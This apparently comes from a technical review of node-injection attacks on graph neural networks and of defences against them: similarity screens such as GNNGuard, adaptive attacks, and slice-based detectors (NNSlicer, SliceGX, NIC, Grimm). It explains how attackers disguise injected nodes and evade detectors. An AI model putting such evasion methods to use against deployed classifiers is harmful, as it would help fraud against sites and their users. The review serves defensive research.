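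These are the misclassification rates for GNNGuard, in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | SEGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products sample | 20.10 | 39.21 | 33.68 | 75.85 |
| Reddit sample | 18.39 | 26.34 | 50.47 | 75.66 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 29.09 | 32.37 | 36.04 | 73.45 |

SEGIA also pushed misclassification to between 79% and 84% for models trained with FLAG. The attacker doesn't need to see the whole graph. On ogbn-arxiv, planning the attack with only a sample of the nodes near the targets lowered GNNGuard's misclassification rate by less than three percentage points.

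Each injected node was limited to one edge, but the number of injected nodes was about 20% of the number in the original graph in all three cases. On ogbn-arxiv, this meant 33,869 new nodes. A factory would surely notice if its network suddenly contained a fifth more devices. None of the test graphs came from an industrial network.

The comparison with other attacks is also unreliable. On the ogbn-products sample, with the same number of injected nodes, Zhang and colleagues report that TDGIA with HAO made GNNGuard misclassify 90.9% of targets, while Liang and colleagues report 33.68%. The papers may have allowed different numbers of edges, but the gap is so large that the ranking of these attacks could easily depend on the setup.

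SEGIA failed on the dense graphs Amazon Computers and Amazon Photo, where the average node has more than 30 neighbours. Under attack, GNNGuard misclassified only 8.36% of targets in Amazon Computers and 6.34% in Amazon Photo. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GNNGuard misclassified about 8.4% of Amazon Computers without any attack, so SEGIA probably had almost no effect there. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found a similar pattern for modification attacks, which succeeded much less often when the researchers chose targets by degree than when they chose them at random. It also notes that many real networks have much higher average degrees than the usual test graphs.

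Liang and colleagues conclude that removing dissimilar edges isn't enough and that operators should validate nodes before the model uses them. An operator could check where a new device came from, then compare its readings with the equipment inventory and communication records. The review site might similarly require proof of purchase before a review creates any edges. Liang and colleagues didn't test such checks. The value of these checks would depend on how much the evidence costs to fake, so a phone confirmation that sells for 8 cents wouldn't add much.

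### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

GNNGuard's collapse under HAO illustrates a common problem in security research. A defence can look excellent if researchers test it only with attacks designed for undefended models, and not with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they picked seven popular defences, including GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard. They designed attacks for each, assuming the attacker knew the model's weights, the data and every detail of the defence. They also tuned each defence to resist these attacks as well as possible without losing accuracy on clean data.

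The defences were on average 40% less robust than they had seemed against attacks planned on an ordinary GCN, as measured by a score that combines accuracy across attack budgets. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set. The first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop.

The basic method for attacking a screen is to consider only edges that would pass it. If a threshold prevents gradient descent from working, the attacker switches the threshold off during the search and back on for the final test. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs so that other researchers can use them as a first check on a new defence. A defence that fails this check isn't robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

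These were modification attacks, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over to injection. Deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard, and an attacker who can only inject nodes can't delete edges. But injection lets an attacker create a node that is both similar to the target and harmful to it, instead of having to find one already in the graph.

The injection attacks in this section are only partly adaptive. HAO assumes that some similarity screen exists, but Chen and colleagues planned their attacks using an ordinary GCN. SEGIA uses a surrogate with a simple screen of its own. QUGIA and JANUS use the target model's outputs but have no access to its weights or threshold. An attacker with full knowledge could probably do more damage, so the accuracies reported here are best read as upper limits on the screens' worst-case accuracy.

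This also helps explain why *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* ranked GNNGuard as the best defence in 2026. The attacks the paper names, such as Nettack, were not built to pass a similarity screen, so GNNGuard can be the best defence against them and still do poorly against HAO.

### Does a screen still raise the attacker's cost?

A defender could argue that a screen is useful even if attackers can pass it, because similar nodes do less damage and the attacker must inject more of them. In the word example, the number of injected papers rose from two to four. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) gives a proof that any effective backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger during training, lowers the expected feature similarity between the affected nodes and their neighbours. But the proof does not support the defender's argument, because it assumes that an attacker has no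 reason to increase similarity, and a screen provides one.

We can test the reply by comparing the damage from an ordinary attack on undefended models with the damage from a disguised attack on screened models. Liu and colleagues' results allow this comparison on six datasets, again with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph. Under TDGIA, the screened models scored 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the undefended ones, so screening helped a little. Under AGIA, one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, the screened models scored lower on four of the six datasets. Under QUGIA, their scores ranged from 2.3 points lower to 1.3 points higher. On this evidence, screening barely reduces the damage an informed attacker can do.

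Chen and colleagues' results are more favourable to the screen. On Cora, GNNGuard's accuracy averaged 44.1% against the five HAO attacks, while the undefended GCN averaged 36.6% across all the attacks. The screen saved at least about seven points of accuracy even after the attacker had adapted, though its advantage is much larger against attackers who ignore similarity.

The best evidence for the defender comes from combining a screen with layer normalisation. The table below compares a GCN with GNNGuard, both with layer normalisation. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy across the ten attacks on the whole test set, five with HAO and five without. All figures are percentages.

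| Dataset | Normalisation only, clean | Normalisation only, worst | With screen, clean | With screen, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.5 | 55.6 | 79.6 | 63.0 |
| Citeseer | 74.7 | 32.1 | 74.3 | 53.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.4 | 54.5 | 71.2 | 63.6 |

The screen raised the worst result by 7 to 21 points. It barely lowered results on clean data for Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv, but lowered them by nearly five points for Cora. The combined model's worst result on Citeseer was still below the 65.6% of a network that ignores edges. Chen and colleagues didn't design any of the ten attacks for this combination, so an attack designed for it might remove much of the remaining benefit.

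## What is model slicing, and how can a slice reveal an adversarial input?

A model slice isolates the parts of a model behind a prediction. A disguised node can pass a similarity screen, but to change the model's prediction it still has to change values inside the model. If the attack produces the label "real" through parts of the model that rarely contribute to that label for genuine accounts, a slice may reveal the attack even when the input looks ordinary.

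Researchers developed the detectors in this section for image classifiers and tested them only on those. An adversarial input here is an image that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies it.

### From programs to networks

Mark Weiser introduced program slicing in 1981. A slice of a program contains only the statements that can affect a chosen variable at a chosen point, and this choice is the slicing criterion. A programmer who sees a wrong number on the screen can slice on that number and ignore the rest of the code. Suppose the review site runs this program for each account:

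```
1  total = sum of star ratings
2  count = number of reviews
3  age = days since sign-up
4  if count > 0:
5      mean = total / count
6  else:
7      mean = 0
8  print(age)
9  print(mean)
```

The slice for the value of `mean` at line 9 contains lines 1, 2 and 4 to 7. A dynamic slice is smaller because it includes only the statements that affected the value in one run. For an account with no reviews, the dynamic slice contains lines 2, 4 and 7.

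Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, applied dynamic slicing to neural networks with a tool called NNSlicer. The criterion is now a set of inputs and a set of output neurons, and the slice consists of the neurons and connections that contribute significantly to those outputs. Almost every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so a slice that kept everything with any effect would contain nearly the whole network.

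### How NNSlicer works

Most neurons multiply each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and add up the results to get an activation value, y. NNSlicer compares these values with their averages and then works backwards from the output:

1. **Profiling.** Run the whole training set D through the model and calculate each neuron's average activation, **ȳₙ = (1/|D|) Σ yₙ(ξ)**, where the sum runs over the images ξ in D. This happens once per model.
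2. **Forward analysis.** Run the image of interest and calculate how far each neuron departs from its average, **Δyₙ = yₙ(ξ) − ȳₙ**.
3. **Backward analysis.** Start at the chosen output neuron. For each neuron n in the slice, calculate the local contribution of every input i: **contribᵢ = CONTRIBₙ × Δyₙ × wᵢΔxᵢ**. Here CONTRIBₙ is the contribution that neuron n has already received from later layers.
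4. **Cut-off.** Sort the local contributions by size and drop as many of the smallest as possible, as long as the sum of their wᵢΔxᵢ, divided by y, stays below a threshold θ in absolute value.
5. **Update.** For each remaining input, add the sign of its local contribution, +1 or −1, to the total for the neuron it came from and the total for the connection. Repeat from step 3 for every neuron whose total isn't zero.

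Suppose an output neuron has three inputs and starts with a contribution of 1. Its average activation is 3, but for this image it is 6.1, so Δy is 3.1.

| Input | Weight | Average value | Value for this image | wΔx | Local contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12.4 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3.1 |
| c | 0.5 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

Suppose the threshold θ is 0.1. Dropping c gives 0.1/6.1, or about 0.02, which is below the threshold. Dropping b as well gives 0.9/6.1, or about 0.15, which is above it. NNSlicer therefore drops only c, then adds 1 to the total for a and subtracts 1 from the total for b.

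Input c supplies 2.1 of the neuron's 6.1, but it supplies about as much for any image, so it doesn't account for this image's high score. Subtracting the averages removes such inputs. Keeping only the signs loses some information, since a and b now count equally even though a had four times the effect of b. Zhang and colleagues chose signs because different operations produce contributions on different scales.

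### Detecting attacks with a second classifier

To build a detector, Zhang and colleagues turned each slice into a list of numbers, one for each connection's contribution. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests, to predict an image's class from its slice alone. They used 10,000 normal images for training and no adversarial ones.

When a new image arrives, the model predicts a label and NNSlicer computes the slice for that label's output neuron. The decision tree then predicts a label from the slice. If the two labels differ, the detector flags the image. For example, an attacker might alter a photo of a cat so that the model labels it "truck". If the slice doesn't resemble the slices of real trucks, the tree will probably choose another label.

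This design may have a flaw. The backward analysis starts from the predicted label, so the last layer of the slice reveals what the model predicted. A tree that relied on that layer would always match the model's prediction and never flag an input. The test can work only if the tree uses connections from earlier layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ResNet10, a small image classifier, with the CIFAR-10 dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They ran 17 attacks on 500 images and gave the detector each successful adversarial image along with its original. For comparison, they trained the same kind of tree on two other inputs: the raw outputs of the model's convolutional layers, and effective paths, an earlier kind of slice. These are the averages across the attacks:

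| Input to the decision tree | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw layer outputs | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Effective paths | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| NNSlicer slices | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial. NNSlicer's recall was 1.00 for every attack. Its precision was at least 0.82 for 15 of the attacks, but only 0.77 for an attack that shifts and rotates the image and 0.65 for one that changes a single pixel.

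Perfect recall is not much better than chance here, because a tree that guessed at random among ten classes would disagree with the model about 90% of the time and so flag about 90% of both adversarial and normal images. The false alarm rate is more informative. With equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, a precision of 0.83 means that the detector flagged about one normal image in five. If only 1% of incoming images were adversarial, about 95% of the flagged images would be harmless.

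### Comparing a slice with reference slices

A defender can also compare the slice directly with slices from clean images and set a threshold, much as a similarity screen does for edges. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, built such a detector from effective paths. Their method starts at the predicted class's neuron and keeps the smallest set of connections whose products wx add up to at least a share θ of that neuron's value, then repeats this for each neuron it reaches.

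A higher value of this θ keeps more of the network, whereas a higher value of NNSlicer's keeps less. The method also uses raw activations instead of departures from the average. In the example above, it would keep only input a at a θ of 0.5. At a θ of 1, it would add c, which hardly changed, and still leave out b, which lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues criticise effective paths for both errors.

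The reference for each class is the union of the paths of all correctly classified training images in that class. The similarity score is the share of the new image's path that lies inside the reference. If an image labelled "truck" has a path of 200 connections and 196 of them appear in the truck reference, it scores 0.98. An altered cat image with 150 of its 200 connections in the reference scores 0.75, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two. Jaccard similarity wouldn't work because the reference is far larger than any single path, so every score would be close to zero.

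For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculate a score for each layer and take a weighted sum. They also subtract the scores for the model's second choice of class. In an adversarial image, the second choice is often the correct class, so its score tends to be unusually high. The detector had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, its AUC against most untargeted attacks was about 0.85 for AlexNet and 0.88 for ResNet-50. The references come only from clean images, but Qiu and colleagues used some adversarial images to fit the layer weights.

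An older detector uses critical data routing paths (CDRPs). For each image, it learns how far it can turn down each channel of the network without changing the prediction. Qiu and colleagues found that a detector based on effective paths was more accurate on most attacks and generalised better to attacks absent from its training data.

It is also doubtful whether paths found by pruning show how the original model worked. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, point out that removing some neurons can activate others that were inactive. They built a pruning algorithm to demonstrate the problem, and about 69% of the neurons it selected had been inactive in the original network, compared with about 8% for the CDRP method with its usual starting values. Selecting neurons by their contribution to the output avoids this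 error. NNSlicer also measures contributions, but it can include an inactive neuron that is usually active.

### Checking one layer against the next

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, borrowed a different idea from software security. Programmers sometimes add checks for invariants, conditions that should hold whenever a program runs correctly. NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking) learns two kinds of approximate invariant from clean images:

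- **Value invariants** describe the usual activation values in each layer.
- **Provenance invariants** describe how the activity in one layer usually leads to the activity in the next.

Modelling the second relationship directly would involve too many neurons, so for each layer, Ma and colleagues keep the network up to that point, freeze its weights, and train a new output layer to predict the class. They then learn which pairs of predictions normally occur in consecutive layers. In one attack on a face-recognition model, layer 17 identified the correct person with 87% confidence, and layer 18 identified someone else with 93% confidence. Such a sudden change is very unusual for a clean image. SliceGX, a tool for GNNs, also cuts a model after its first few layers but keeps the original predictor.

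A final classifier combines all the checks. Across 11 attacks and 13 models, NIC detected at least 89% of adversarial images in every test and 100% in most. It wrongly flagged 2.5% to 4.2% of clean images in the small datasets and 7% to 16% in ImageNet. Value invariants worked better against most attacks that change many pixels slightly, while provenance invariants worked better against most that change a few pixels a lot.

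A later review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), retested NIC on handwritten digits. NIC still detected almost every image altered by two standard attacks, but it flagged about 10% of clean images, compared with at most 3.8% in the original tests. The review's settings may explain the difference, since they allow roughly 10% of clean training images to fall outside the learned boundary.

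### Cost and choice of cut-off

Slicing is slow. These are the times that Zhang and colleagues report for NNSlicer, leaving out the one-off profiling step:

| Network | Weights | One image on its own | Per image in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42,784 | 4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| ResNet10 | 300,000 | 39 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 553 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

Slicing 10,000 training images for ResNet18 in batches would take more than five days. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because companies already spend weeks training large models. Their argument doesn't apply to the nine minutes needed to check a single new image.

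Slicing can be made faster. Qiu and colleagues needed 68 seconds to extract a full path from ResNet-50 but 0.8 seconds for a partial path, and in tests on AlexNet the last three layers were enough to detect most attacks. In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) designed hardware for path extraction. In ordinary software, their basic method took 15 times as long as the prediction itself on AlexNet and 51 times as long on ResNet-50. With the hardware and a simpler selection rule, it added about 2% to the prediction time on AlexNet but lost some accuracy.

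Estimates of how much time NIC takes vary widely. Ma and colleagues report that it adds less than 30% to the running time, while *AdvCheck* (2023), which presents a competing detector, estimates 102 seconds per image on VGG19, another image classifier. The gap is so large that the two implementations must differ greatly.

The cut-off, θ, affects both accuracy and running time. In Gan and colleagues' tests on AlexNet, accuracy rose from 0.86 at a θ of 0.1 to 0.94 at 0.5, then fell to 0.91 at 0.9. When θ is high, the reference paths for different classes overlap more and become harder to tell apart. Running time rose throughout, from 4.7 to 25.7 times that of a normal prediction. Qiu and colleagues found detection less sensitive to θ, with almost no change between 0.5 and 1.

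Slices also depend on the particular network. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a detector that uses internal representations is tied to the model that produces them. A site that retrained its model every week would probably have to rebuild its references and detector each time.

### Attackers who target internal activations

All 17 attacks in the NNSlicer tests were designed only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker would also try to make the internal activations look normal, for example by making them more like those of a genuine image from the wrong class.

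Gan and colleagues tried this against their own detector. It became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, but they report that it still worked. Their attack matched activations instead of the path itself, because selecting a path involves sorting and thresholds, which gradient descent can't handle directly. A better approximation of path matching might reduce the detector's accuracy further.

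Ma and colleagues also attacked NIC with full knowledge of how it works. The attack failed completely when they limited how much weight it could give to fooling the system over keeping the image unchanged. Without that limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on two datasets. NIC still made the attack harder, since each image took about 20 minutes to create instead of one second when NIC used three detectors, and many of the images became unrecognisable to people.

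Similar detectors have done less well in independent tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes an attack that completely defeated a detector trained on the inner layers of an image classifier. The attack could also work without access to the detector. On handwritten digits, 84% of the adversarial images made to fool one copy of the detector also fooled a second.

AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) is closer in design to NNSlicer. It finds the neurons that matter for recognising a face, strengthens them in a copy of the network, and flags an image if the copy and the original disagree. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0% with attacks that aimed for any wrong label, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade AmI. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*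 (2023) disputes this result, reporting that AmI with different settings still works against Carlini's attack. But it also finds that AmI is very sensitive to those settings, which is a serious weakness when the defender doesn't know what attack to expect.

Even defences that their designers had tested against adaptive attacks have often failed later. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 of them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then defeated four detectors, two of which use internal activations. One of those two compares an image's activations with a stored pattern and applies a similarity threshold. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the new attack succeeded essentially every time.

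None of these independent tests included NNSlicer. Its signs, cut-offs and decision tree block ordinary gradient descent, and trial and error would be slow, since a thousand attempts at 39 seconds per slice would take about 11 hours. But attackers have got around similar obstacles by replacing the steps that block gradient descent with smooth approximations, so NNSlicer's perfect recall applies only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

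### Slicing for other purposes

Zhang and colleagues also used NNSlicer to shrink models. When they needed a network to recognise only some of its ten classes, they could remove 55% of the weights and keep about 80% accuracy without retraining.

*NeuSemSlice* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds the critical neurons for each class and merges the results across classes. It uses these neurons to compress models, adapt them to new data and teach them new tasks without losing old ones. It doesn't detect attacks, but one of its experiments is relevant to detection. When Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution across the whole dataset, switching off lower-ranked neurons sometimes hurt accuracy more than switching off higher-ranked ones, so contribution scores can be a poor guide to which neurons matter. *Slice and Explain* (2026) uses "slicing" differently, to mean dividing the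 range of possible inputs into smaller parts to speed up logical explanations of a network's predictions.

NNSlicer can't yet slice a GNN. It has backward rules for five operations common in image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues list graph convolutional networks among the models it doesn't cover. They expect the missing rules to be easy to add.

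## Can model slices expose injected nodes in a graph neural network?

No published detector appears to use slices, critical neurons or sub-networks of a GNN to find injected nodes. SliceGX slices GNNs, but it is a tool for explaining and debugging predictions. The case for slicing therefore rests on how SliceGX works and on related methods tested only against other attacks.

### How SliceGX cuts a GNN into layers

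Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliceGX*, divide a GNN into an encoder, which contains the message-passing layers, and a predictor, which turns each node's final representation into a label. An l-sliced model keeps the first l layers and attaches the original predictor to them:

**Mˡ(G, v) = f₂(zᵥˡ)**

Here G is the graph, zᵥˡ is node v's representation after l layers, and f₂ is the predictor. A three-layer model M has the slices M¹ and M², and M³ is the whole model. Each slice gives the label that the model would predict if it stopped early. An analyst who finds a fake review labelled as genuine can check which layer first gives the wrong label.

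SliceGX attaches the model's existing predictor to earlier layers without retraining anything. NIC, the image-model detector that also compares layers, trains a new output layer at each cut, but Yu and colleagues argue that retraining would create a different model from the one they want to explain. However, the predictor was trained only on final representations, so its output may be unreliable for earlier ones. The method also requires every layer to produce representations of the same length. It wouldn't work on the two-layer GCN of Kipf and Welling, because the second layer produces the class scores directly and there is no separate predictor to attach.

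SliceGX then looks for a small connected subgraph S that explains the label at layer l. S must meet one of two conditions:

- **Factual:** S is enough to produce the label. The model and the slice both give v the same label on S alone as on the whole graph, so M(G, v) = M(S, v) = Mˡ(G, v) = Mˡ(S, v).
- **Counterfactual:** the label depends on S. The model and the slice agree on the whole graph, so M(G, v) = Mˡ(G, v), but both give a different label once the edges of S are gone.

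Both conditions require the slice to agree with the full model, which protects against unreliable slices but makes attacks harder to study. If an attack changes the label only at layer 2, the one-layer slice disagrees with the full model, so no subgraph can explain the final label at layer 1. The analyst would have to use SliceGX to explain the slice's own label instead, which it allows.

Many subgraphs may qualify, so SliceGX prefers those with a high score:

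**f(S) = γI(S) + (1 − γ)D(S)**

I(S) is the share of the graph's nodes that the chosen nodes influence. A node counts as influenced if a chosen node within l hops has at least a minimum share of the total influence on it. D(S) is the share of nodes whose representations differ from that of a nearby chosen node by at least a threshold distance. In one example with seven nodes, the best three influence all seven and meet the distance threshold for six. With γ at 0.7, they score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6/7, or about 0.96.

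The search adds nodes two at a time, picking the pair that raises the score most, and includes any nodes needed to connect them to the target. If the result meets neither condition, SliceGX swaps out the lowest-scoring nodes. If that fails too, it returns the target's whole l-hop neighbourhood.

This score could easily miss an injected node. I(S) counts how many nodes the explanation influences, not how strongly it influences the target, so a fake account with a single edge adds little to it. A fake account with strange features would raise D(S), but not if the attacker disguises the account to pass a similarity screen.

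### Fidelity and the misclassified fraud node

Yu and colleagues trained three-layer GCNs on six graphs and explained predictions for 100 nodes in each. They measured two quantities. Fidelity+ is the average fall in the predicted label's probability after removing the explanation's edges, and should be high. Fidelity− is the average fall when only the explanation remains, and should be low. The table compares SliceGX with the best result from any of six other explanation tools:

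| Dataset | Fidelity+, SliceGX | Fidelity+, best other | Fidelity−, SliceGX | Fidelity−, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| YelpChi | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Amazon products | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

SliceGX was also 6 to 55 times faster than the others. But the explanations could be very large, because they could include up to 5% of the graph's nodes. In YelpChi, that allowed about 2,300 reviews to explain one prediction, far too many for staff to check by hand. On the Amazon graph, the limit was over 78,000 products, and the explanations still left out much of what the model used.

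The result closest to fraud detection is a single case in which a three-layer GCN labelled node 6515, a fraudulent review, as benign. The one-layer and two-layer slices both labelled it correctly, so the mistake appeared at layer 3. Yu and colleagues compared the explanations for layers 2 and 3 and traced the likely cause to node 306, a benign node three hops away. They suggest fine-tuning the third layer or using a two-layer model.

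An analyst looking for an injected node would want this kind of result, which identifies one distant node as the probable cause. However, node 306 wasn't injected, and there was no attack. Yu and colleagues also don't report rerunning the model without node 306, which would have tested their diagnosis directly.

### Can the layer where a label changes reveal an injected node?

The argument in this part is reasoning from how message passing works, since nobody appears to have tested it.

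In a GNN that takes a plain mean, the output of the one-layer slice M¹ for a target depends only on the features of the target and its direct neighbours. A node injected two hops away therefore doesn't change that output, so if the attack succeeds, the label must change at layer 2 or later. More generally, a node h hops away can't affect the target's output in a slice with fewer than h layers.

Take the earlier two-layer suspicion model, with a target that scores +1 and neighbours that score +1, +1 and −1. The attacker injects one account with a score of −7:

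| Injected account | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, fake | 0.63, fake |
| Attached to a suspicious neighbour | 0.5, fake | −0.04, real |
| Attached to the target | −1, real | −0.4, real |

In the second row, the two slices disagree, which is a clue to the cause. If the site has stored the target's earlier outputs, its staff can compare them with the new ones. If the output is unchanged at layer 1 but changed at layer 2, the cause is two hops away. Without stored outputs, staff can't rule out a direct neighbour, which may shift the layer 1 output without changing its label and then change the label at layer 2.

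In the third row, the slices agree on "real", as they might for any honest customer. Published attacks often attach the injected node directly to the target. TIRBA, the attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, always does this. The G-NIA attack of Tao and colleagues can attach the node to either the target or one of the target's neighbours, so the argument applies to only some of its injections.

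The weights in a GCN weaken the argument further. A new account attached to the target's neighbour raises that neighbour's d, the number of neighbours it has, counting itself. This lowers the neighbour's weight in the target's sum at the first layer, before the new account's features can reach the target.

This can be enough to change a label. Suppose a target with a score of −0.6 has one neighbour, which has a score of +1 and two other neighbours. The target has d = 2 and the neighbour has d = 4, so the one-layer sum is −0.6/2 + 1/√8, or about 0.05, and the prediction is "fake". After the attacker attaches two accounts to the neighbour, its d is 6 and the sum becomes −0.3 + 1/√12, or about −0.01. The one-layer slice now predicts "real", even though both new accounts are two hops away, and it does so whatever features they have. The effect is limited because the attacker can shrink the neighbour's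 contribution but can't reverse it. The problem applies to Yu and colleagues' main experiments, which all used GCNs.

Nodes that aren't under attack can also change label between layers, as node 6515 did. An early slice uses less of the graph, and more distant neighbours may provide good evidence for a different label. The predictor may also be inaccurate on early representations. Yu and colleagues don't report how often slices disagree on ordinary nodes, which strongly affects how many alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are under attack, and all 100 change label between layers, along with 10% of the rest. A detector that flagged every change would flag the 100 targets and 990 unaffected accounts, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

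### Neurons that react to an attack

A defender could also look for the neurons that an attack disturbs. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* that attacks affect only a small portion of a GNN's neurons and that defenders could find and repair them.

There is little evidence that model slices can expose injected nodes in a graph neural network. One paper defines a neuron's sensitivity as the average difference between its outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same inputs. For the GNN, however, it compares weights. It trains a two-layer GCN on a clean graph and on an attacked one, then plots the change in each weight as a heatmap. Most of the heatmap is pale, meaning little change, but the paper gives no percentage. It also doesn't show how much the weights differ between two training runs on the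 same clean graph, so some of the dark spots may have nothing to do with the attack.

The comparison can't reveal evasion attacks either, because injecting nodes after training leaves every weight unchanged and the heatmap would be blank. A detector would need to compare activations, as NNSlicer does. The study didn't test injected nodes. Its attacks were Metattack, Nettack and random changes, all applied to the graph's structure before training.

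A different clue may come from another of its measurements, betweenness centrality, which is how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. The average was about five times as high for Metattack's changes as for the original graph, and about six times as high for Nettack's. This clue probably wouldn't work for an injected node with one edge, which can't lie on a path between two other nodes and so has a betweenness of zero.

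### Using explanation tools to find bad edges

Explanation tools try to identify the part of the input graph behind a prediction. GNNExplainer, one of the best known, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the model as confident as possible in its original prediction. The edges with the highest weights form the explanation, so if an attacker's edge caused the prediction, it should be among them.

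Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, tested whether GNNExplainer exposes edges added to attack a GCN whose weights were already fixed. For each of 40 target nodes, the attacker could add as many edges as the target already had. They then counted how many of the added edges appeared in GNNExplainer's top 15. On Cora, the top 15 included 63.83% of the edges that Nettack added, but these made up only 12.78% of the list, or about two of the 15 edges.

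Low precision was partly unavoidable, since three added edges can fill at most three of the 15 places on the list. The high recall is also limited evidence that GNNExplainer finds the edges that caused the mistake. When the attacker added edges at random to nodes of the desired class, the list still contained 55.40% of them, so GNNExplainer may be finding edges close to the target as much as harmful ones. But the random edges also changed about 63% of predictions, so many of them belonged on the list. A better comparison would be how often the target's original edges appear on it.

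Attackers can also fool explainers. Fan and colleagues designed GEAttack to hide its added edges from GNNExplainer. On a measure of how highly the explainer ranked added edges, GEAttack scored about half as high as Nettack in a network of papers linked by shared authors, but only slightly lower on Cora and Citeseer. All the attacks in these experiments added edges between existing nodes, and Fan and colleagues leave injected nodes to future work.

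*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) tests edges more directly. It repeatedly removes random edges and flags nodes whose predictions vary a lot. In the one-layer suspicion model, an injected neighbour with a score of −4 turned the target's prediction from "fake" to "real". If a defender drops each edge with 20% probability, the prediction returns to "fake" in nearly one run in five, and only in runs that remove the injected account's edge. The prediction would hardly vary for a target with many neighbours that support its label. However, the prediction for an honest account with few neighbours might vary just as much as an attack victim's.

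The method targets backdoor attacks, as does *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which examines how the parts of a hidden trigger relate to one another and influence the rest of the graph. Attaching a trigger subgraph to a victim node is very similar to injecting nodes, so both methods may be worth adapting to node injection. However, a backdoored model has learned an unusually strong response to its trigger, while an evasion attack exploits a model's ordinary behaviour, so its effect may be harder to distinguish from that of a legitimate neighbour.

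### Monitoring a layer during training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grimm*, come closest to a working detector based on a GNN's internal layers. Grimm connects to one layer and records how each node's features there change over the course of training. They call this record a feature trajectory. It then uses a method modelled on the human immune system, which removes immune cells that react to the body's own tissue:

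1. Generate many possible trajectories, within limits set by the model's training settings.
2. Discard those that resemble trajectories from a part of the graph known to be clean. The rest become detectors for abnormal behaviour.
3. Flag any node or edge whose trajectory is close enough to the detectors.
4. If a flagged node has a flagged edge, delete the edge. If all its edges look normal, assume that the attacker deleted one and try to restore it.
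5. Return the model's weights to their values from a few rounds earlier, then continue training.

Liu and colleagues tested Grimm on graphs in which Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, Grimm had no trusted part of the attacked graph and used clean trajectories from elsewhere.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN with Grimm | Grimm, no trusted part |
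|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 71.0 |
| Citeseer | 62.7 | 66.9 | 70.8 | 68.4 |
| Pubmed | 70.0 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 52.3 | 70.6 | 82.1 | 76.5 |

Grimm clearly helped the GCN, but it did no better than deleting edges with low Jaccard similarity on Cora, and slightly worse on Pubmed. In the main tests, it was also trained on a trusted tenth of each graph. Its advantage is that it doesn't change the model's design and can protect other types of GNN. With GraphSAGE on Cora, it raised accuracy from 63.9% to 79.5%. It worked better when connected to deeper layers, which suggests that later layers might also be more useful than the first for a slice check.

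Liu and colleagues also used two other attacks, CLGA and RL-S2V, but none of the three attacks added nodes to the graph. If a fake account is present during training, its edges might well have abnormal trajectories, and deleting all of those edges would remove the account's influence. Grimm can't detect a fake account that arrives after training, because trajectories exist only while the model is being trained.

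### Combining a screen with a slice check

Because a disguised node still has to change the prediction, a slice check could complement a similarity screen. On the review site, a combined defence might work like this:

1. When new accounts arrive, score their edges and cut those below the similarity threshold. This is cheap enough to do for every edge.
2. Run the model and compare its predictions with those from before the new accounts arrived. Select existing accounts whose labels have changed, especially from "fake" to "real".
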